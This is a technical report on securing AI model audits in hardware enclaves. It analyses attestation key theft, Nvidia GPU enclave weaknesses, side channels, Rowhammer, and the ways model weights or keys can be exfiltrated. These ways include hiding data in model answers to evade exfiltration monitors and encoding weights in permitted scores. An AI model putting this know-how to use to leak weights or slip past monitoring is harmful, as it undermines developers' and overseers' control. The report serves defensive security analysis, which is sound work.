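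AMD offers cloud companies an alternative signing key, the VLEK, for their SEV-SNP machines. *TEE Anchor* (Sakurai, 2026) explains that AMD's key service manages a seed for each registered cloud company and derives the VLEK from it. A report signed with a VLEK helps customers by showing which cloud company the machine belongs to. But it also means that a secret behind the signature exists on AMD's servers and not only in the processor.

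A chip maker can also share one secret among many chips. Mithril Security's *Another Intel SGX Security Flaw?* examines a claim that somebody had extracted SGX keys from the fuses of an Intel processor. The extracted keys were still encrypted, and Mithril Security, which sells enclave-based products, concluded that the weakness was real but not exploitable. But the key that protects them is the same in every chip made from the same mask, the template used in production. If that key leaked, Intel could not replace the fused secrets, because it burns them into the chips during manufacturing.

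Ritual's engineer suggests that the US government could order a chip maker to hand over the attestation keys of particular machines. The order could be a national security letter, a demand for records that forbids the recipient to tell anyone about it. The government issued more than 11,000 of these letters in 2023. The engineer calls the scenario speculative, and nobody has shown that the government has ever obtained an attestation key this way. To use the keys, the government would also need the cloud company's help to get between the customer and the machine.

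How much this matters depends on who is auditing whom. A commercial developer already runs its models on chips from the same companies, so an audit requires little additional trust in them. But for an inspection agreed between rival states, Gloria Z thinks relying exclusively on makers based in one country would probably be unacceptable.

### Deployments that accepted outdated machines

Attestation can also fail without forgery, if the recipient accepts a genuine quote from a machine with a known flaw. An SGX machine can regain its trusted status after a flaw only when its manufacturer releases a new BIOS and somebody installs it. To investigate how often this kind of failure could happen with SGX, Van Schaik and colleagues checked BIOS updates from six manufacturers for fixes to six serious vulnerabilities. The typical manufacturer took 52 days after a vulnerability became public to release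 fixes for half of its products. HP took 25 days and Lenovo took 125.

Because of these delays, CyberLink accepted machines that Intel's service reported as out of date. Otherwise, many customers who had paid for PowerDVD could not have watched their discs. An AI developer doesn't have to accept such machines, because an audit needs only a few servers.

But a strict check helps only if the maker reports the machine's status accurately. In August 2022, other researchers disclosed ÆPIC Leak, a flaw that exposed SGX secrets through leftover data in the processor. Van Schaik and colleagues bought a vulnerable server and registered it on Secret's live network almost two months after the disclosure, when Intel's service still classed the machine as trusted. They then extracted the consensus seed, a 32-byte secret from which anyone could derive the keys to every private transaction since the network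 introduced private contracts in 2020.

*How Stuff Gets eXposed*, the researchers' SGX.Fail website, explains why Intel's service accepted the machine. Intel may wait before rejecting unpatched machines to give manufacturers time to distribute a fix. For ÆPIC Leak, Intel had planned to wait until March 2023, seven months after the disclosure. After the researchers reported the problem, Intel moved the date up to November 2022 for some machines and January 2023 for popular servers and desktops.

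Secret stopped registering new machines in early October 2022 and later moved to a new seed. Neither step could protect the old transactions, because any vulnerable machine that had joined before the freeze kept an encrypted copy of the old seed on its disk, and its owner could break the encryption at any time. Secret's developers estimated that 4% of the machines registered before the freeze were potentially vulnerable, and nobody can tell whether any of those machines' owners carried out the attack.

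An audit enclave that saves the weights' decryption key to the host's disk would create the same risk, because a flaw discovered next year could expose a key delivered today. The audit program can avoid this by keeping the key only in memory and erasing it at the end of the session.

### Revocation

When a maker learns that someone has stolen an attestation key, it can add the key's certificate to a public revocation list. Anyone who checks the list will reject quotes that depend on that key. When a flaw affects a whole line of processors, Intel instead releases a microcode update. Updated processors derive new keys, and recipients stop accepting the old ones. Intel calls this trusted computing base (TCB) recovery.

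Both remedies require somebody to notice the theft. The function Verify takes a public key, a message and a signature, and it returns the same result whether the signature came from Intel's quoting enclave or from a thief's laptop. Checking the quote more carefully would not expose the forgery. The recipient would need other information, such as a report that the key has leaked or evidence that the machine is not where it should be.

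Intel's certificate ties a stolen key to the chip it came from, so every forgery carries that chip's identification number, as Sakurai points out. Once the theft is known, a single entry on a revocation list can block all quotes from that chip. A developer who notices the same chip number in two places at once also has reason to be suspicious. The older form of SGX attestation, which Secret and PowerDVD used, made forgeries harder to trace because its signatures could prove that a chip belonged to a group without revealing which chip had signed.

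TCB recovery works well against a flaw that Intel can repair, since the old keys become useless and the attacker cannot steal the new ones in the same way. It does little against TEE.fail, because an attacker whose key has expired can install the update, attach the probe again and read the new key. If the maker blocks that chip, the attacker can buy another server. Sakurai adds that revocation by the maker can be slow, because somebody has to report the compromised machine before the maker can act.

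### One machine's secrets or every verifier's trust

A side channel usually exposes what one machine is processing while the attacker watches, so the attacker has to attack a second machine to steal from it. A stolen attestation key, by contrast, lets the thief forge quotes repeatedly, against every developer or auditor who accepts quotes from that chip. The key doesn't decrypt anything in other people's enclaves, and a genuine audit enclave on another server stays as safe as it was.

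Keysight (2025) describes this as "Break Once, Run Everywhere". *πCreds* (2026) goes further and says that key extraction completely invalidates attestation's guarantees. That is true for a recipient who relies on the quote alone, but less so for one who also knows which machine should be answering. The thief then has to impersonate that machine, and a key from a different chip carries the wrong identifying number.

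Automata's software checks quotes for other blockchain projects, so one theft can affect many of them. Chuang and colleagues got a forged quote past its checks on a test network. Ritual's engineer counts 11 live blockchain networks where Automata runs the same kind of check, with many projects relying on it. Some of these projects add their own checks, such as lists of permitted network addresses. The projects that had published a response to the 2025 attacks either already restricted who could take part or began to do so afterwards.

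The easiest way to protect an AI audit against a false result is to rerun the tests with another host. If one of several hosts is honest, its scores will differ from the forged ones and reveal the fraud. But each additional host also increases the developer's risk, because somebody could steal the weights from it.

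## GPU enclaves: what is protected and what has been shown to leak

In an audit of a large model, the weights pass through the processor's enclave and then stay in GPU memory for the rest of the session. TEE.fail and the attacks before it target Intel and AMD processors. Nvidia's GPU enclave has a different design that avoids some of the processors' weaknesses, but Nvidia publishes little about how it works.

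### How a GPU joins the enclave

Besides the cores that do the computing, an H100 contains several small security processors. Gu and colleagues worked out what these processors do from Nvidia's patents, its open-source driver code and their own experiments. A session goes roughly like this:

1. Secure boot. The GPU starts with code built into the chip and loads only firmware that Nvidia has signed. A signature doesn't show that the firmware is free of known flaws, so attestation also has to check the version.
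2. Key exchange. The Nvidia driver inside the confidential virtual machine and a processor on the GPU agree on a master secret, which the host cannot learn by watching their messages. They derive all the session's other keys from it. An H100 has 44 of these, with separate keys for traffic in each direction.
3. Firewall. Normally, an administrator on the host can read the GPU's memory and control registers over PCIe. In confidential mode, the GPU blocks access to nearly all the registers and to a protected region of its memory. Once a computing core has used the protected region, it can no longer use memory outside it, so a GPU program cannot simply write the weights to a place the host can read.
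4. Attestation. The GPU signs a report with 64 measurement records. Software in the virtual machine compares them with reference values from Nvidia and asks an Nvidia service whether the company has revoked any of the certificates.
5. Transfer. The GPU cannot read the virtual machine's private memory. The virtual machine therefore encrypts the weights and puts the ciphertext in a bounce buffer, an area of ordinary memory that the GPU and the host can both read. The GPU fetches the ciphertext and decrypts it into its protected region.
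6. Shutdown. The GPU deletes the session keys and wipes its memory before the host can access it again.

For the PCIe link, Nvidia uses a form of encryption called AES-GCM, which Nertney and Mandakolathur (2025), in *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs*, the company's white paper, describe. Each message has its own 96-bit number, the initialization vector or IV. In simplified form, the sender of message i computes

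(Cᵢ, Tᵢ) = GCM(K, IVᵢ, Pᵢ), with IVᵢ₊₁ = IVᵢ + 1

Here K is the session key, P is the data, C is the ciphertext, and T is a tag, a keyed checksum that reveals any change to the message. Because the IV changes every time, encrypting the same data twice gives different ciphertexts, so an attacker cannot build the kind of dictionary that WireTap used.

The counter also stops replay, because the receiver keeps its own count and ignores any number sent with the message. Suppose the host records message 7 and resends it when the receiver expects message 12. The receiver computes a tag using IV₁₂, finds that it doesn't match the message's tag, T₇, and rejects the message.

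This protection adds little overhead to a link because messages arrive in order, so each channel needs only one counter per direction at each end. Programs read memory in any order, which is why the version numbers that Intel dropped from server SGX added much more overhead.

Confidential mode also disables the GPU's debugging port and performance counters, and it limits the server's remote-management controller to basic information about the card's health. Nvidia also offers a development mode that keeps the encryption but turns the performance counters back on. A developer should check the GPU's report and reject a GPU in this mode, because an attack on AMD's processors used performance counters to recover a complete RSA key.

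### Hopper, Blackwell and Rubin

The H100 does not encrypt its own memory while it runs. *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified* (Gu, Stephen and colleagues, 2025) explains that the GPU relies entirely on access control, such as the firewall, because Nvidia considers attacks on the memory inside the chip package impractical. This weakness is hard to exploit because the memory has no socket for an interposer. An attacker would have to open the package, with a high risk of destroying the chip.

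It is less clear whether Blackwell, the generation after Hopper, encrypts its memory. Nertney and Mandakolathur mention keys "used to encrypt and decrypt the virtual machine and GPU memories", but they write this about both generations, and Hopper does not encrypt its memory, so the phrase doesn't establish that Blackwell does. The white paper presents encrypted links between GPUs as an advance in Blackwell but makes no such claim about memory encryption. Unless Nvidia states otherwise, a developer should assume that the weights are in plaintext in Blackwell's memory too.

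The two generations compare as follows:

| | Hopper | Blackwell |
|---|---|---|
| GPU memory | Not encrypted | No clear statement from Nvidia |
| Traffic between processor and GPU | Encrypted, through bounce buffers | Encrypted, through bounce buffers or directly |
| Traffic between GPUs over NVLink | Not encrypted | Encrypted |
| GPUs in one confidential virtual machine | One, or all eight in certain servers | Up to eight |

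The white paper does not cover Rubin, the next generation, so it leaves all four rows open for an audit on Rubin hardware.

In Hopper's eight-GPU mode, data travels unencrypted over NVLink, Nvidia's fast connection between GPUs, so anyone who managed to tap the link could read it. When several GPUs run a model together, they exchange intermediate results. During fine-tuning, they often also exchange gradients, the corrections that training makes to the weights, and they may exchange the weights themselves if each GPU stores only part of the model. Tapping a link inside the server would probably be harder than putting a probe in a memory socket, but a developer can avoid relying on that difficulty by asking for Blackwell GPUs.

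The limit of eight GPUs matters for the largest models. Eight H100s with 80 GB each have 640 GB of memory, which a model with 640 billion weights would fill at one byte per weight. Full fine-tuning takes several times more memory, because the program also stores gradients and other running values for the weights. A larger model would have to run across several confidential virtual machines, and the audit program would have to encrypt the traffic between them, which would add code for both parties to check.

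Confidential mode mainly slows traffic between the processor and the GPU, because the software has to encrypt the data and copy it through the bounce buffer. Once the weights reach the H100, it computes with them in plaintext as usual, so an audit that loads a model once and then runs thousands of tests should lose little time. An audit should lose more if it keeps moving data back and forth, for instance because the model doesn't fit on the GPUs or because fine-tuning stores some values in the processor's memory.

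Many small transfers are also inefficient. Gu and colleagues found that, on one route, transfers of up to 256 bytes all took about the same time, because most of it was the fixed overhead of each request.

Blackwell GPUs can encrypt PCIe traffic in hardware, without bounce buffers, if the CPU and any switch between the two also support it. Nertney and Mandakolathur expect this to be faster, but they give no measurements for ordinary use or fine-tuning.

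### The IBM and Ohio State analysis

Gu and colleagues, from IBM Research and Ohio State University, tested one H100 attached to an SEV-SNP virtual machine on an AMD server. They added recording code to Nvidia's open-source drivers, loaded modified libraries to observe the closed-source ones indirectly, and read the shared memory from the hypervisor, as a malicious host could. They presented the results at the MLSys conference in 2026.

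The researchers tested the firewall by reading the GPU's entire 16 MB register space four bytes at a time, which took about 4.2 million reads. With confidential mode off, 7.94% of the reads returned a value. With it on, 99.78% returned zero, but 1,042 locations still returned something else. Nvidia doesn't publish what its registers do, so outsiders cannot tell whether those locations reveal anything useful. The researchers asked Nvidia to explain them.

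They then examined the six routes by which data travels between the virtual machine and the GPU. The most serious weaknesses were in the route that the driver uses to send commands to the GPU. The driver encrypts each command but leaves its header in plaintext. The host can find these headers easily because the table that lists their addresses begins with its own address. The host only has to check memory every 4,096 bytes for a location that contains its own address.

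The headers show when the driver sends commands and sometimes what kind they are. The host can also change the pointers that mark the next command to read or write. Gu and colleagues say that changing these pointers could make the GPU repeat commands, skip them or run them in a different order. They do not report stealing data this way.

Other routes had smaller leaks:

- Small memory transfers took less time than transfers of 4,096 bytes, so the host may be able to infer their size.
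- The host could alter pointers that tell one of the security processors where to find its commands. The driver signs those commands, so the processor should still reject any that the host has written.
- The signals that confirm the wiping of memory had no protection, so the host could tamper with them.
- A pointer in an exposed register showed when a GPU program had made a memory error. Such errors are rare, and the researchers considered the risk low.

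These findings contradict the white paper's claim that everything entering or leaving the GPU is encrypted. A host could use the leaks to learn something about what the GPU is doing, and perhaps to disrupt it, but the findings do not include a way to read weights or prompts.

But the researchers could not examine the route that model weights take, which matters most to a developer. The weights travel through CUDA, Nvidia's platform for running programs on its GPUs, and the relevant parts of CUDA are closed. The researchers list both confidentiality and integrity on this route as unknown and offer only what they call reasoned speculation about how Nvidia must protect it. If Nvidia made a mistake there like the plaintext headers, they would not have found it.

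Gu and colleagues reported all their findings to Nvidia's security team but do not say how the company responded. They noticed that newer drivers use separate keys for wiping memory, where earlier ones reused a key from another task. One of the new keys is not used yet, and they suspect that Nvidia plans to encrypt the wiping commands with it.

### What other customers on the same server can learn

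Two attacks published in 2026 let one customer learn about another customer's work on the same server. The researchers demonstrated both on ordinary machines, without confidential virtual machines.

Nazaraliyev, Zhang and Abu-Ghazaleh (2026), in *PAGE404*, studied the GH200, which combines an Arm-based processor and a Hopper GPU in one module. When the GPU has read from a page of the processor's memory enough times (256 by default), the hardware signals the driver to move that page to the GPU. Nvidia's Multi-Instance GPU (MIG) feature lets cloud companies divide a GPU into partitions for different customers. The researchers found that these partitions share the counters that track the reads and the driver that moves the pages.

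Two programs in separate partitions can use the counters to communicate:

1. The receiver reads one of its own pages repeatedly and waits for it to move to the GPU.
2. To send a 1, the sender reads many pages of its own. The hardware has a limited number of counters, so it discards the receiver's count to make room, and the receiver's page doesn't move on time.
3. To send a 0, the sender does nothing, and the page moves as expected.

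This channel carried 8,500 bits per second with a 1.5% error rate. In a second version, the sender kept the driver busy and the receiver measured how long its page took to move. That version reached 8,100 bits per second with a 4% error rate but worked in only about half of the runs.

Both channels require a deliberate sender, which in an audit would mean that somebody had hidden malicious code in the agreed program. Nazaraliyev and colleagues also spied on programs without such code. They identified, with up to 94% accuracy, which of 20 language models another customer was running. Accuracy fell to 72% when they trained the classifier on one cloud provider's machine and tested it on another's. They also estimated how many tokens, or word pieces, a small model had processed, with an average error of 4.6.

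Nvidia told the researchers that it did not consider this a security issue, because the leak is coarse and customers who don't trust each other do not share NVLink. The researchers replied that their attack doesn't need a shared NVLink connection, which is a fair answer to the second point. Nvidia's first point is stronger, since the spy learned the type and length of a job but none of its contents.

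The attack does not directly apply to an audit in a GPU enclave. The customers in the experiment ran containers, which isolate programs but share one operating system and, in this case, one GPU driver. In the modes the white paper describes, a confidential virtual machine has its own driver and one or more whole GPUs.

The second attack works even when each customer has a separate GPU. In *A Footprint-Sensitive Cross-GPU Timing Channel Through the Shared Host Memory Subsystem* (November 2026), Song, Cao and colleagues exploit the fact that several GPUs access main memory through the same memory controller. The attacker's GPU repeatedly reads its own data from main memory and times each read. When the victim's GPU writes to main memory, the attacker's reads slow down, typically by nanoseconds.

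The slowdown depends mainly on how many different pages the victim uses. A unit called the IOMMU translates the addresses each GPU requests into physical addresses and caches recent translations. If the victim uses too many pages, the IOMMU has to look up translations in main memory, and these lookups compete with the attacker's reads. The signal disappeared when the researchers switched the IOMMU off and returned when they switched it back on.

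Two cooperating programs could use this channel to exchange 20 bits per second almost without error. Song and colleagues also used it to estimate how long a language model's answers were. When the attacker could tell where each answer began and ended, the estimated and true lengths had a rank correlation of about 0.99, where 1 means the attacker ranked all the answers correctly by length. On three larger models, the complete attack worked in six of nine attempts.

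If a model's refusals are short and its answers are long, the attacker can also infer whether it refused a request. This inference had 95.5% balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracy on refusals and on answers) on one small Qwen model, but it was unreliable on a Llama model and failed on a Mistral model that rarely refused. In an audit, a host could use such a channel to estimate how many of the auditor's dangerous requests the model refused, without seeing the requests.

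The researchers used Nvidia workstation and server cards with confidential computing off. Some of their results suggest that the attack would be harder with it on, since Nvidia's confidential mode normally transfers data through bounce buffers, and such transfers produced no usable signal. Blackwell's direct encryption removes these buffers, so somebody should test the attack on that configuration.

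The attack also requires the victim to write to main memory steadily, as a model does when it is too large for its GPU. It did no better than chance against a production system that wrote in short bursts. An audit should leak little this way if the model stays entirely in GPU memory.

A developer or auditor could rent the whole server to prevent attacks by other customers. That would not stop an attack by the host, because Song and colleagues could also detect a GPU's activity with a program on the server's main processor.

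### Rowhammer

Rowhammer is a way to change data in memory without writing to that data. A program reads one row of memory cells so often that electrical disturbance flips bits in a neighbouring row. Researchers first demonstrated it on ordinary computer memory and have recently extended it to GPU memory.

Nazaraliyev and colleagues summarise the new work. GPUHammer was the first of these attacks on GDDR memory, a type used in many graphics cards, and its bit flips made machine-learning models less accurate. GPUBreach and GeForge changed the GPU's page tables, which control the memory each program may use, to give the attacker unauthorised privileges. GDDRHammer used a GPU to attack other parts of the computer. GPUThor then caused exploitable bit flips on GPUs with error correction, the usual defence against such faults.

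A bit flip could change an audit's result by making a dangerous model perform worse on the auditor's tests. Control of the page tables would be more serious for the developer, because it could let a malicious program read another program's data. The H100 relies on access control to protect unencrypted memory, so an attacker who defeated the access control would face no second barrier.

But these Rowhammer attacks are weak evidence against GPU enclaves. Nazaraliyev and colleagues mention no demonstration in confidential mode, and the H100 uses a different type of memory, HBM. An attacker also normally has to run a program on the GPU to hammer its memory. During an audit, the GPU belongs to one confidential virtual machine, and both parties can inspect the program it runs. Rowhammer is a greater danger on a GPU shared between customers, which is another reason not to share one.

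### Whether GPU enclaves have been broken

None of these experiments extracted weights, prompts or encryption keys from a GPU in confidential mode. Gu and colleagues tested that mode and found leaks in the traffic around the encrypted data. PAGE404 and the cross-GPU timing channel reveal general information about a workload on machines with that protection off. HyperTheft targeted small models on AMD processors, and the TEE.fail researchers relayed a genuine GPU's report without breaking into the GPU. A developer who refuses an audit by claiming that researchers have already stolen models from Nvidia's enclaves is therefore claiming more than these experiments showed.

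As Gu and colleagues point out, a GPU enclave is compromised when the processor's enclave is compromised. The virtual machine's memory holds both the weights and the session keys for traffic to the GPU. A host that can read this memory, as FABRICKED allows on SEV-SNP, can therefore read the weights and decrypt the traffic. An attacker who takes control of the virtual machine can also tell the GPU to send the weights back.

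Nvidia's white paper makes this dependence hard to see. One stated goal is that interposers on buses "such as PCIe and DDR memory" cannot leak data. Nvidia can pursue that goal on the PCIe link, where it designed the encryption, but for the virtual machine's memory it relies on Intel and AMD, whose threat models exclude such attacks. A developer who read only the white paper would expect protection that neither processor maker offers. Nvidia published this version of the paper two months before TEE.fail became public.

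GPU enclaves have had little independent scrutiny. Nvidia released its first white paper on them in July 2023, and two years later Gu and colleagues described their study as the first in-depth examination of the design. Nvidia has opened part of the driver, but the firmware and much of CUDA remain closed, so the researchers had to guess from patents what some components do. They couldn't establish which of two security processors produces the attestation report, because Nvidia's descriptions differ.

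The lack of published breaks is therefore less reassuring than it would be for a product that many teams had studied. SGX looked much safer before researchers had spent years attacking it. SGX's history isn't evidence that the GPU has similar flaws, and the GPU's design avoids two known ones, the repeated ciphertexts on the bus and the exposed memory socket. But a developer's own experience of running models on Nvidia chips provides little reassurance, because the developer trusts the people who control the machines in its data centre and has never depended on the GPU to keep secrets from them.

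## From a break to stolen weights: keys, slow leaks and permitted outputs

An attacker can steal a model's weights from an enclave audit in four ways. One is to get the decryption key, either by stealing it or by sending the developer's key server a forged quote. Another is to read the weights directly from memory. An attacker who can do neither might still collect the weights slowly through a side channel. A dishonest auditor can also hide the weights in the results it is allowed to take away, which requires no attack on the enclave.

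These routes differ enormously in how much data the attacker has to move. The leading closed developers don't disclose the size of their models, but Mistral Large 4 has a published size of 1.05 trillion parameters. At one byte per parameter, the weights of a model that size fill 1.05 terabytes, or 8.4 trillion bits. The key that decrypts them may be only 32 bytes, or 256 bits.

### The key

If the developer stores the encrypted weights on the host's disks, a dishonest host already has the file and needs only the 32-byte key to decrypt it. An outsider needs both the file and the key, and can get them with a forged quote, because the fake enclave can request them just as a real one would. Copying 1.05 TB over a 10-gigabit connection takes about 14 minutes. Changing the key afterwards doesn't help, because the old key still decrypts the attacker's copy.

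An attacker can also get the key without breaking the enclave. Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe an intruder who takes over the developer's cloud administrator account and edits the key server's access policy to permit decryption. For especially risky models, they suggest keeping the key server offline except when an enclave needs the weights. This suits an audit because the enclave needs the key only at the start of a session.

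NVIDIA's *Trust & Threat Model* calls this step the "model-key gate" and describes the weights as readable only inside the measured workload and the protected GPU session, which is true only if the attestation quote is genuine.

### Reading memory directly

If a host can read the virtual machine's memory, as FABRICKED allows on AMD's SEV-SNP, it can copy the weights on their way to the GPU, so stealing them takes about as long as loading the model. An attacker using TEE.fail's passive probe can't do this, because they can recognise only repeated or guessable values.

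A model of this size doesn't fit on eight H100s, so an audit on that hardware would need at least two confidential virtual machines. An attacker reading memory would have to break into all of them to get the whole model, but if the developer encrypted the whole file with a single key, an attacker could break into just one and steal the key. Encrypting each machine's share with its own key prevents this.

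### Slow leaks

For a side channel, the time needed is the size of the secret divided by the speed of the channel. One of the GPU channels in PAGE404 carried 8,100 bits per second. At that speed, the weights would take

8.4 × 10¹² bits ÷ 8,100 bits per second ≈ 1.04 × 10⁹ seconds

or about 33 years. The key would take three hundredths of a second. The same division works for results that the developer permits to leave, if the audit program limits their volume:

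| Channel | Speed | Time for the 256-bit key | Time for all the weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timing between GPUs | 20 bits per second | 13 seconds | 13,300 years |
| Page movement on a shared GPU | 8,100 bits per second | 0.03 seconds | 33 years |
| Permitted results, limited by volume | 1 GB per day | Less than a second | 2.9 years |
| Permitted results, 10,000 right-or-wrong marks | 10,000 bits per day | First day | 2.3 million years |

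The length of an audit also limits how much can leak. In a two-week session, the channel of 8,100 bits per second could carry 1.2 GB, about 0.12% of the model. Both GPU speeds in the table depend on a cooperating sender. A host that only watches an honest program can collect only what the program happens to leak.

The sums leave out several things that favour the attacker, the simplest of which is compression. An attacker who rounds each weight from eight bits to four loses some quality but cuts the 33 years to about 16. Code inside the enclave could also use the large model to train a small one and leak that instead. A model with two billion parameters at four bits each takes up 1 GB, which could leave in one day under the limit in the table. The attacker would get a far weaker model, but one trained with full access to the original.

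Weights leak much faster through many channels in parallel. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) considers an attacker who controls 10,000 servers and takes a ten-thousandth of the weights from each. At 8,100 bits per second per server, leaking the whole model would take 29 hours instead of the 33 years needed with one server. A company that serves a model to the public may have that many servers, but an audit needs only a few. Leaks across several audits over the model's lifetime are a more realistic danger. Ten dishonest auditors who each took a different part of the model, at 1 GB a day, could together assemble all of it in 105 days.

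Part of a model can be worth stealing too. A random tenth of the weights will not run, but it could help a competitor understand how the developer built the model. The developer may also consider the model's structure a trade secret, and a few hundred bytes can describe the number and sizes of its layers. *Auditing a frontier model without seeing its weights* (McCann-Sayles and Verma, 2026), a post by the enclave company Tinfoil, notes that even the size of the weights file can be highly sensitive.

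Rinberg and colleagues point out that a leak lasting months or years may finish only after the model has lost its value. This is reassuring about commercial value, since competitors will have built something better by then. It is less reassuring for a model that can help people make weapons, because the model will be just as dangerous in three years.

### Hiding data in ordinary answers

Rinberg and colleagues study an attacker who has taken over the server that runs a model and hides the weights in the model's answers to users. A language model often has several reasonable choices for the next word, and the attacker can encode data in which one is chosen. If the server sends out about 1 TB of data a day, the attacker can extract a 1 TB model in roughly a day.

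Their defence is to send some answers to a separate, trusted server, which runs the model again with the same random numbers and checks whether it would have chosen the same words. Small numerical differences between machines cause innocent mismatches, so an attacker can still hide a little data in the answers. In tests on a Qwen model with 30 billion parameters, the defence cut the amount an attacker could hide to less than 0.5% of the original, so a leak that would have taken one day would take more than 200 days.

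Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr (2026), in *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration*, improved the check by adding up weak evidence over many answers, but some slow leaks still escaped detection. On the same Qwen model, an attacker who knew the random numbers could send about 0.03 bits per token without raising an alarm in 250 answers. At that rate, leaking the weights of the 1.05-trillion-parameter model would take 280 trillion tokens, but leaking a 256-bit key would take only about 8,500, the length of a long magazine article. Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues conclude that such monitoring can slow the theft of a whole model without protecting small secrets.

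The audit program should therefore erase the decryption key as soon as it has loaded the weights, before any of the auditor's code runs. Waiting until the end of the session is too late. An auditor who extracted the key would also need the encrypted file to get the weights, but would already have that file if the audit ran on the auditor's own server.

### What permitted results reveal

The auditor can take away anything that the agreed program releases. *auditor in a box tools for third party auditing*, a LessWrong post, argues for the strongest form of the enclave's promise, that information never leaves the box unless the signed code releases it. That is right unless the hardware is broken, but it makes the developer's safety depend on reading the code correctly.

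For white-box work, the code has to release more than a score. McCann-Sayles and Verma describe a design by Pour Demain, a Brussels think tank, since built as a prototype, that lets an auditor do four things:

- capture activations;
- steer the model by altering its activations;
- see which of its specialised parts, called experts, handle each token;
- compute input gradients, which show how strongly a result depends on each part of the input.

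Some activations and gradients are simple calculations on a model's weights and can reveal them. Suppose one step of a network multiplies its input x by a small table of weights W, with first row (3, 1) and second row (2, 5). If x is (1, 0), the activation Wx is (3, 2), the first column of W. If the auditor asks how the first output changes with the input, the gradient is (3, 1), the first row. Measuring both columns or both rows would reveal the whole table.

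In a real network, the auditor doesn't choose the input to an inner layer directly, although steering comes close. But an auditor who collects enough different inputs X and the matching outputs Y can solve for the weights:

W = YX⁻¹

This works for the parts of a network that only multiply and add, which hold most of the weights. Recovering a table with 10,000 rows and 10,000 columns requires 10,000 such outputs, each with 10,000 numbers. That is as many numbers as the table has weights, so the auditor would have to take out at least as much data as if they copied the table directly. A limit on data volume therefore works about as well against stolen activations as against stolen weights.

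The limit has to be strict, because raw activations are large. If a model has 100 layers and each produces 10,000 two-byte numbers per token, the activations for one token take up 2 MB. A gigabyte therefore holds the activations for 500 tokens, about a page of text. An auditor who studies deception in thousands of conversations can't export the raw activations for all of them. It makes more sense to analyse the activations inside the enclave and release only the conclusion, such as how often a detector found signs of deception.

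Logits, the scores that a language model gives to every possible next token, can reveal its structure even without access to the inner layers. The model usually computes them by multiplying the output of its last layer by a table of weights. If that output has 10,000 numbers and the vocabulary has 100,000 tokens, the lists of logits can vary in only 10,000 independent ways. Someone who collects slightly more than 10,000 lists, about 2 GB at two bytes per number, can work out the layer's size. The same lists reveal the table of weights, though scrambled by an unknown transformation.

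*Frontier Model Extraction/Distillation* (2026), one person's proposal for an internet standard, groups logits with weights as information that needs a stricter release policy than ordinary answers. For most audits, the probabilities of a few chosen answers would be enough.

Fine-tuning can produce an adapter, a small set of extra weights that changes the model's behaviour. A common method leaves a table W as it is and adds the product of two narrow tables:

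W′ = W + BA

If W has 10,000 rows and columns and the narrow side of A and B is 16, the adapter has 320,000 numbers instead of 100 million. It cannot run as a model on its own, but it reveals the size of W, and its values carry traces of the gradients that produced it. It can also carry hidden data. With one such adapter in each of 100 layers, someone could hide 4 MB in the least significant bit of each number, and the adapters would work almost exactly as before.

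The developer can keep adapters in the enclave. An honest auditor has little use for an adapter outside it, because an adapter does nothing without the original weights. A complete set of fine-tuned weights must also stay inside, because it is the developer's model with small changes.

Long transcripts pose a different risk, because someone can use them to train another model to answer in a similar way, a process called distillation. LawAI, a legal research organisation, objects to calling this model theft, because the original remains a black box to the person copying it. But according to CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, a US House committee unanimously approved a bill in April 2026 that treats "model extraction attacks" by certain foreign entities as a threat to national security.

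An audit adds little to this risk if the model is already on sale, since anyone with an account can collect transcripts. It adds more if the model is unreleased or if the auditor sees answers that safety filters would normally block. A volume limit can help here too. Ten thousand tests with answers of 1,000 tokens produce about 40 MB of text, so a limit of 1 GB a day would be 25 times larger than needed, even if the auditor ran every test in one day and took all the text.

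### Hiding weights in a score

An auditor who supplies the scoring code could try to hide data in the score. Suppose the model answers 870 of 1,000 questions correctly and the program reports 0.8704163. The true score is 0.870, and the remaining digits could encode part of a weight. Reporting only the number of correct answers removes those extra digits. Malicious code could still report a false number, but a score with 1,001 possible values carries at most about 10 bits. At that rate, leaking the whole model would take 840 billion scores.

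The redaction scheme that Trask and colleagues propose doesn't prevent this. Hidden code can call only functions without network access, but these include ordinary arithmetic, which is enough to turn a weight into something that looks like a score. The agreed program then releases the score. A developer who accepts hidden scoring code should therefore have the program fix the form of the result in code that both parties can read.

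A program that works as intended can also release more than people expect. Trask and colleagues describe a framework in which the evaluator receives aggregate metrics, but in their test of a Google model, staff of the auditing organisation AVERI decrypted the model's answers and judged them. This is reasonable for a benchmark of harmful prompts, because a person may need to read an answer to judge it. The developer therefore has to plan for text leaving the enclave, even in the simplest kind of audit.

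### A bound on extraction

*Securing deep third-party frontier AI evaluations* proposes controlling these results with a "governed egress pipeline that bounds extraction risk". It combines the pipeline with enclaves and a standard interface through which auditors request signals from inside the model. It offers three ways to deploy the system, each dividing trust differently among the parties.

The simplest bound of this kind comes from counting. A result of B bits has at most 2ᴮ possible values. If p is the attacker's chance of guessing a secret before seeing the result, the chance afterwards is at most

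p′ ≤ 2ᴮ × p

For a random 256-bit key, p is 2⁻²⁵⁶. A ten-bit score could raise this to 2⁻²⁴⁶, which is still too small for guessing to work. The bound holds however the attacker encodes the data, so the developer doesn't have to foresee every trick. But it protects a model only if several assumptions hold.

All the data must go through the pipeline, but a forged quote or a memory attack bypasses it, and a side channel adds its own bits to B. Even the channel between GPUs, at 20 bits per second, could carry 3 MB in two weeks. If the developer cut the permitted results from 3 MB to a few kilobytes but didn't deal with the side channel, about 3 MB could still leak.

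The count must also carry over between sessions and cover all auditors together. Since a replay attack could reset a counter inside the enclave, the developer should keep the total on its own key server and refuse to release the key once the total reaches the limit.

The assumption that the number of bits measures the harm is harder to defend. The bound isn't useful for a secret that fits within B, such as the model's structure. It also depends on p, which is larger if the attacker already knows a lot. A thief doesn't need the exact weights, which are almost impossible to guess. A competitor with a similar model might need only a small part of the original, or a few of its training tricks, to catch up.

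The proposal also describes its interface as exposing signals "without revealing raw parameters". This is too strong as a general claim, because the gradient in the small example above was a row of the weights. Besides limiting volume, the interface would have to restrict which layers the auditor can measure and which inputs or directions it can choose. The proposal describes the underlying enclave technology as ready for production, but says the interface still needs to be built and tested. The enclave's security matters just as much for the bound, since limiting permitted results gives little protection if somebody can steal the key.

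### Reviewing the results of white-box work

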